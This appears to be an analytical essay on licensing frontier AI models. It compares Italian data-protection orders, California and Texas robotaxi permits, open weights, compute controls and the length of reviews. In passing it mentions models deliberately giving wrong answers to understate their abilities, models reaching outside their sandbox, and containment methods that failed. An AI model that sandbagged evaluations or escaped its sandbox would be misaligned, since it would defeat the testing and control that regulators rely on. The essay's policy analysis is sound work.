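On March 30, 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on April 28 after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

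During the four-week block, Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The order had stopped only ChatGPT, and OpenAI's underlying models remained available through other companies' products, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

The 2025 order had less effect. That January, the Garante asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, how it handled personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it or used the website could still reach the service, at least at first. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could download the model or use a copy on another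 company's servers.

The DeepSeek order had no end date, and DeepSeek did not reach a quick agreement as OpenAI had. OpenAI probably cooperated because it had paying customers in Italy and wanted to grow in Europe. DeepSeek had less to lose, and an order against the company could not affect the copies of R1 that other people held.

Both cases show that a national order works best against a company that controls its model and wants to stay in the country. But both orders concerned personal data, so they are not evidence of how a government would handle a model that was dangerous in itself.

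### Cars and state borders

A regulator can find a robotaxi much more easily than an AI model. The DMV knows each test car's identification number and license plate, police can see the car and stop it, and the state controls the roads. A robotaxi also has to be physically present to pick up a passenger, so riders cannot use a VPN to get around a local restriction.

Permits for cars are territorial too, and companies have taken advantage of differences between states. At least 26 states have less prescriptive rules than California, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. A 2017 Texas law let companies run driverless cars without a special permit if the cars could obey traffic laws, recorded data, and were registered and insured. It also barred cities from adding their own rules.

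Under a 2025 Texas law, companies have needed authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles since May 2026 to run driverless vehicles commercially. A company must certify that its vehicles meet the state's conditions and give emergency services a plan for dealing with them. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization. Texas can thus withdraw permission, as California can, but it doesn't require California's three stages, minimum test miles or long review.

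Several companies launched in Texas before the state required authorization. Waymo began offering rides in Austin through Uber in March 2025. Tesla started its robotaxi service there that June, with an employee in the passenger seat, while its California service still depended on a human driver. Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, a year before California lifted its ban on heavy autonomous vehicles. FreightWaves reports that many trucking companies based in California had to test in states such as Texas, which is still the center of the industry.

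California lost some business and early experience to Texas, but it kept control of its own roads. A truck that Texas had approved could not legally drive itself into Los Angeles. An AI company, however, could move its servers to Texas and still serve Californians, so a state license for AI would have to apply to the service that residents receive, wherever the servers are.

A local order can also have effects elsewhere. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide after California's order, although no other state had required it to. An AI developer might likewise restrict its model everywhere if a regulator found a fault in every copy, but it could also withdraw the model from one market and keep selling it in the rest.

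### Federal preemption

A state license would also have to avoid federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The federal government sets standards for vehicle design and performance, and states may not set different standards for the same features. States still control licensing, traffic law and the use of their roads. California has been able to create its permit program because there is no federal standard for the driving system as a whole.

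Congress could reduce that room. In early 2026, NACTO warned that proposed legislation could take more authority from states and cities. In November, however, the DMV was still able to bar Waymo from freeways, so the state kept its main power over robotaxi operations.

The division of power over AI is less settled because there is no comprehensive federal AI law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so laws such as California's SB 53 stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

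Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centers, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The new Congress might be more willing to regulate AI, but a national law could still replace stricter state rules, so a state that created a license now would risk losing it within a few years. A federal license would avoid that risk and cover every American developer.

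### A hosted model

A hosted model is the easiest kind to regulate because the developer can stop serving it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Restricting the model in only one place is harder because, although a developer can block users by location, some will use VPNs to get around this.

Even a perfect block might not protect the region it covers. If the Commission made a developer withdraw a model from the EU, a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lisbon. By contrast, a robotaxi that California has taken off its roads can no longer hit anyone there. A regional order works well against harms to a model's users, such as misuse of their personal data, but is much weaker against cyberattacks. To guard against those, the developer would have to change the model or its safeguards worldwide.

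### A model used only inside the company

The AI Act may not cover internal use at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market," as quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers testing. If they are right, a developer could run a dangerous model on its own servers for months and the Commission could not restrict it.

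The exemption does not free a developer from complying once it puts the model on the market, according to an explanatory passage quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024). The wording also suggests that testing a model already on sale would not qualify. KultureGeek notes that developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to assess and reduce risks from development. Bloomberg's sources said that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

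That argument might support a fine, especially if the developer later released the model. It is a weaker basis for stopping internal use, because withdrawing a model from the market has no effect if it was never there. The developer's home government is better placed to act. California or the United States could require OpenAI to get a license for internal use and could send inspectors to San Francisco to check, which the EU could not easily do. Either regulator would first have to know that the model existed.

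### Open weights

Open weights are the hardest case. The AI Act can cover a free release, and the Commission can ask a company to take down its download page. But while a carmaker can trace most of the vehicles it recalls, nobody has a complete list of the people who copied the weights or passed them on. A regulator would therefore need to act before publication, either by approving the release or by learning of the plan in time to use an urgent measure.

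A government could require developers in its own territory to get that approval, but it would have little control over a foreign developer that published its weights abroad and had no business in the country. This also limits what a license for hosted models can achieve, because people denied a hosted model may soon be able to download an equally capable one.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Suppose a developer is ready to release a hosted model on January 1, and a regulator delays it until July 1. If open-weight developers' progress doesn't depend on that release, a comparable open model appears around May 1. The regulator has then delayed public access to the capability by only four months, and the last two months of the delay mainly hurt the licensed developer and its customers.

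The delay would be longer if open-weight developers learn from hosted models, for example by training on their answers, because without a hosted model they might not catch up by May. The delay would then last the full six months. The four-month figure is also a general estimate. The gap could be much longer for a skill that depends on scarce data, or shorter for one that many developers are trying to improve.

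A license that delayed public release by four months could still give defenders a head start like the one Project Glasswing provided, but only if it let them use the model during the delay. A total ban would leave them no better prepared when the open version arrived. If the estimate is right, a suspension as long as Cruise's, which lasted more than a year, would probably do little to keep a capability from the public, though it could still punish a developer or force it to fix a fault in its own service.

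### Market access, computing power and agreements between states

Supporters of licensing have three main replies to these limits. The simplest is market access. A developer that wants European customers has a reason to obey the Commission, just as OpenAI had a reason to satisfy the Garante. A large market can therefore influence companies outside its borders, including publishers of open weights if they also sell a hosted service. It has much less influence over companies that do no business there or would rather leave than accept its rules.

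By controlling computing power, governments could reach companies that they cannot reach through market access. Belfield proposes an agreement under which countries could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Many steps in the chip supply chain each involve only one to three companies, he notes, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he uses for comparison has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Governments could give every advanced chip a unique identifier and audit a random sample. To check for secret training runs, they could also send chips a cryptographic challenge, which a chip busy with other work would fail to answer in time.

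This could delay the training of new open models, and might also reveal large internal runs. It would have less effect on models whose weights are already public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Governments could, however, forbid large cloud companies to host a banned model. Determined users could still run it on their own hardware, but it would be harder to use at scale.

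Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. International agreement is also difficult because each government may hope its own companies will gain if others slow down. According to Uuk's summary of the Financial Times report, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections, and Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several advocacy groups back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

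For hosted models, an agreement could begin with only the few countries where the leading developers are based. To control open weights for longer than four months, it would also need every country whose developers are about four months behind the leaders, including China.

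## Approval times and the pace of model releases

How much a license would delay AI models depends on how long the regulator takes to decide. California's robotaxi permits provide some examples, and most took longer to approve than a leading AI model usually stays in the lead.

### How long California takes

The DMV checks a deployment application twice and has 30 business days each time to raise problems, which adds up to twelve weeks, or slightly more with public holidays. Neither these time limits nor Section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), sets a deadline for the decision itself. Section 38750 requires the DMV to approve an application once the department is satisfied that the cars are safe.

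The California DMV's rules bar approval of driverless cars until 30 days after a public notice, but an ordinary application does not need a new notice. Under section 38750, the DMV posts the notice when it adopts its regulations. It did so on March 2, 2018, and began approving applications on April 2. New regulations might need a new notice.

The California Public Utilities Commission's review times for Waymo have varied widely. Waymo's first application to sell driverless rides took 241 days, based on the commission's dates. Staff then approved two expansions in 42 and 54 days, and a third, much larger one in 198 days. These figures exclude the DMV's review, which came first.

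Waymo accounted for 14 of the 198 days that approval took. Staff took 93 days to ask for more information and, after Waymo answered, another 91 to approve the expansion. A deadline that applied only to the company would therefore have shortened the process very little.

### How quickly models replace one another

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. Between February 2024 and Epoch's analysis in July 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If every developer had submitted its model for a twelve-week review on the day the model took the lead, at least half the models would have lost the lead before the review ended.

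Developers also replace their own models this quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and followed it with Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. The gaps between releases were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, all under twelve weeks. The next table shows what would have happened to three models if their developers had filed for approval on the day they released them.

| Model | Filed | Twelve weeks later | Successor ready |
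|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | October 16 | Opus 5.5, September 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | November 24 | Fable 5.2, November 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | November 26 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 |

In each case, the developer would have had a newer model ready before the regulator had finished reviewing the old one. The developer could withdraw the first application and file another for the newer model, which would waste the regulator's work. Or it could save up several improvements for one large release, which would give everyone less chance to learn from small steps.

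The regulator would also have had several reviews open at once. From September 22 to October 16, it would have been examining four models from only two companies: Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The delay would be shorter than the table suggests, because developers finish a model before they release it. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra 27 days before the release, on August 7. If it had applied for approval that day, a twelve-week review would have ended on October 30, eight weeks after the actual release. Being overtaken would also matter less to a developer if its competitors had to wait as long.

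The public would still get each model later. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a twelve-week delay would lower the best public model's score at any given time by about 3.2 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Software updates under a standing permit

Robotaxi companies avoid most of this waiting because section 228.12 requires new approval for changes to where and how a car drives, but not for an ordinary software update. The California DMV also requires applicants to certify that they will update their driving systems as necessary to improve safety, and by the date any change in traffic law takes effect.

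The DMV may not hear about a driving software update. Section 228.12 requires a company to report a new telephone number for its representative within ten business days, but it does not mention new driving software. A company can lose its permit for failing to report changes to the information in its application, so it would probably have to report an update that made part of the application untrue, though it would not need approval.

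Waymo's recall of June 2026 shows why it is useful to allow fixes without a long review. Waymo decided on the recall on June 8 and had updated every car by June 29. A twelve-week review would have lasted until August 31. Until then, the cars would have had to stay off freeways or use software that Waymo already knew was faulty.

The drawback of not requiring outside approval for Waymo's fix became clear in the autumn, when its cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven more times. However, a review might not have caught the problem. The first of these entries came in October, at least 14 weeks after Waymo began returning to freeways. If there were no others in between, the new software could have passed a twelve-week road trial.

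A condition on the update might have worked better than a review. For example, the DMV could have let Waymo install the fix immediately but required it, after the first new entry, to stay off the freeways until it had explained the cause. That might have prevented most of the later entries without delaying the repair.

An AI regulator could not simply copy California's approach. New driving software does the same job in the same places, so the approved domain limits the harm it can do. But a new version of a general-purpose model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved more than twice as many of Irregular's security challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. An improvement that large is more like adding freeways to a robotaxi permit than improving how the car turns left. A license would need some way to distinguish updates that add abilities from those that refine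 existing ones, or to control both without examining each update.

### Licensing the developer

With a developer license, the regulator would examine the company once and then let it release models without applying for each one. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out. An entity license could cover matters that change slowly, such as how the company protects its models from theft and records incidents.

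*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies on the grounds that any threshold based on a model's characteristics soon becomes outdated. Some thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which developers had improved through extensive reinforcement learning after initial training, even though these models were plainly at the frontier. The paper also suggests that models may one day keep learning while in use. If a model's weights changed every day, a regulator would struggle to say which version it had approved.

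These are good reasons to license developers, but not to make licensing the only check. A developer license would let an approved company release any new model, including one with a dangerous ability that nobody expected. The regulator would be relying on the company's procedures, which can fail. If OpenAI and Anthropic had received licenses in early 2026, regulators would have relied partly on containment methods that failed within months.

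Suspending the whole company over a fault in one model would also be drastic. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to restrict one model without revoking the developer's license, just as the DMV can restrict a deployment permit without revoking the manufacturer's license.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain the software after the device goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, it might retrain a program that looks for tumors to read images from a new scanner.

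A frontier developer's plan could cover better misuse filters, corrections to a model's behavior and small gains in ability. For each change, the developer would run agreed tests and send the regulator the results on the day of release. An update that made the model much better at finding security flaws would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

A plan would also avoid a dispute over "material change" like the one the DMV had when it drafted its 2026 rules, because the company and the regulator would agree in advance which changes count.

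Small changes can add up. Suppose a plan allowed any update that raised a model's score on the Capabilities Index by less than 2 points. Five updates of 1.6 points each would raise it by 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The regulator should compare each update with the last version it fully reviewed, rather than the version just before it. But the frontier rises by 2 points in a little over seven weeks, so a developer keeping pace would soon need another full review. A general index is also a poor measure of danger, so a real plan would need separate limits for skills such as cybersecurity.

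The plan would let through any harmful change that its tests missed. A plan would probably allow an update like Waymo's June fix, since it was meant to correct a known fault without extending the service. The risk of missing a harmful change is greater for a general-purpose model than for a medical device. A program that looks for tumors does one task, and doctors can check its answers against later diagnoses. Nobody can list every use of a chatbot, so an update that improves one kind of answer may worsen another that nobody tested.

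### Filing with a right to object

A regulator could also let a developer release a model after a fixed period unless the regulator objected. Early American drug law worked this way. According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 act gave the FDA 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962.

The main advantage of a time limit on review is that the developer knows the longest it will have to wait. A four-week limit starting on August 7, when OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, would have ended on September 4, one day after the actual release. But OpenAI was still testing the model for most of that time, so the regulator would have had to accept results as they arrived and be able to extend the review if the important ones came late.

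A deadline could also help a licensing requirement survive a legal challenge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would be lawful in the United States even if the First Amendment protects language models, partly because its procedures give developers legal safeguards. That argument would be weaker if a regulator could delay a decision indefinitely.

The danger is that an application is approved if the agency doesn't respond in time, the reverse of California's rule for robotaxis. If four large applications arrived within a few weeks, an understaffed agency might properly examine only two, and the other models would go on sale anyway. The FDA's history also suggests that the review period can be too short, since Congress tripled the FDA's after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly in other countries.

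A right to object suits hosted models better than open weights, because the developer can still withdraw a hosted model if the regulator notices a problem in the fifth week. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats API access and the release of weights as separate gates, and a regulator could give them different timetables. A developer could need explicit approval to publish weights, however long the review took.

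### Full review above a threshold

If the regulator required a long review only when a model crossed a capability threshold, most new models would not need one. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is an example of such a threshold, although a regulator would have to write its own definition and check the results.

The rule would need to specify what happens after a developer first crosses a threshold, because its later models will usually be above it too. GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met it in November. A rule covering every model above the threshold would have required three full reviews in eleven weeks. If it covered only the first model to reach each level, it would have required two, one for GPT-6 Astra and one for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was OpenAI's first public model at the High level in AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2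 Sol could have gone through a shorter process that checked whether Astra's safeguards still worked.

A threshold lets through a model whose score understates its abilities, perhaps because it refused many questions or deliberately gave wrong answers. It also lets through dangers that the tests don't cover. In 2023, a regulator might not have thought to test whether a model could escape from its training environment. Low-scoring models should therefore still go through the objection period, and the regulator should be able to order a full review if it sees something alarming.

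### The benefits and costs of delay

Delay can also make a release safer by giving testers more time. The UK's AI Security Institute did not have enough time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent. Defenders can use the time too, as Project Glasswing's partners did in the nine weeks between getting access to Mythos Preview and the public release of Claude Fable 5. If a developer will wait nine weeks by choice, a twelve-week review of an unusually dangerous model is not absurdly long.

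This argument for a waiting period depends on someone using the time. The public record contains no new safety evidence from Waymo during the 93 days before CPUC staff asked the company for more information. A regulator could justify a waiting period more easily if outside testers had the model from the first day and vetted defenders could use it.

Delaying a release also delays its benefits, including safety benefits. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. If a review had held back Mythos 5.2 for twelve weeks, approved users still on Mythos 5 would have been left with the worse-behaved model for longer. A license should therefore offer a faster route for a new version that is safer than the current one and no more capable in dangerous areas. Mythos 5.2 might not have qualified, because it was also better at finding bugs.

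Opponents of licensing also argue that delays would help foreign competitors. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum gap of four months. If American developers released every model twelve weeks later, their average lead in public releases would shrink to a little over four months and their minimum lead to about five weeks. A review as long as the CPUC's 198 days would reduce the average lead to about two weeks.

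These figures somewhat overstate the loss. An American developer could keep improving its next model while the regulator reviewed the current one, so the delay would affect its sales more than its research. Chinese developers might also progress more slowly if they had to wait longer to study American models. Inside the United States, foreign companies' hosted models could also need a license, so their developers would have to wait too. But customers abroad could switch to a Chinese model at once, and the lost sales would leave American developers with less money for research. The competition argument is therefore weak against a four-week objection period but strong against a regulator that can take more than six months over a routine release.
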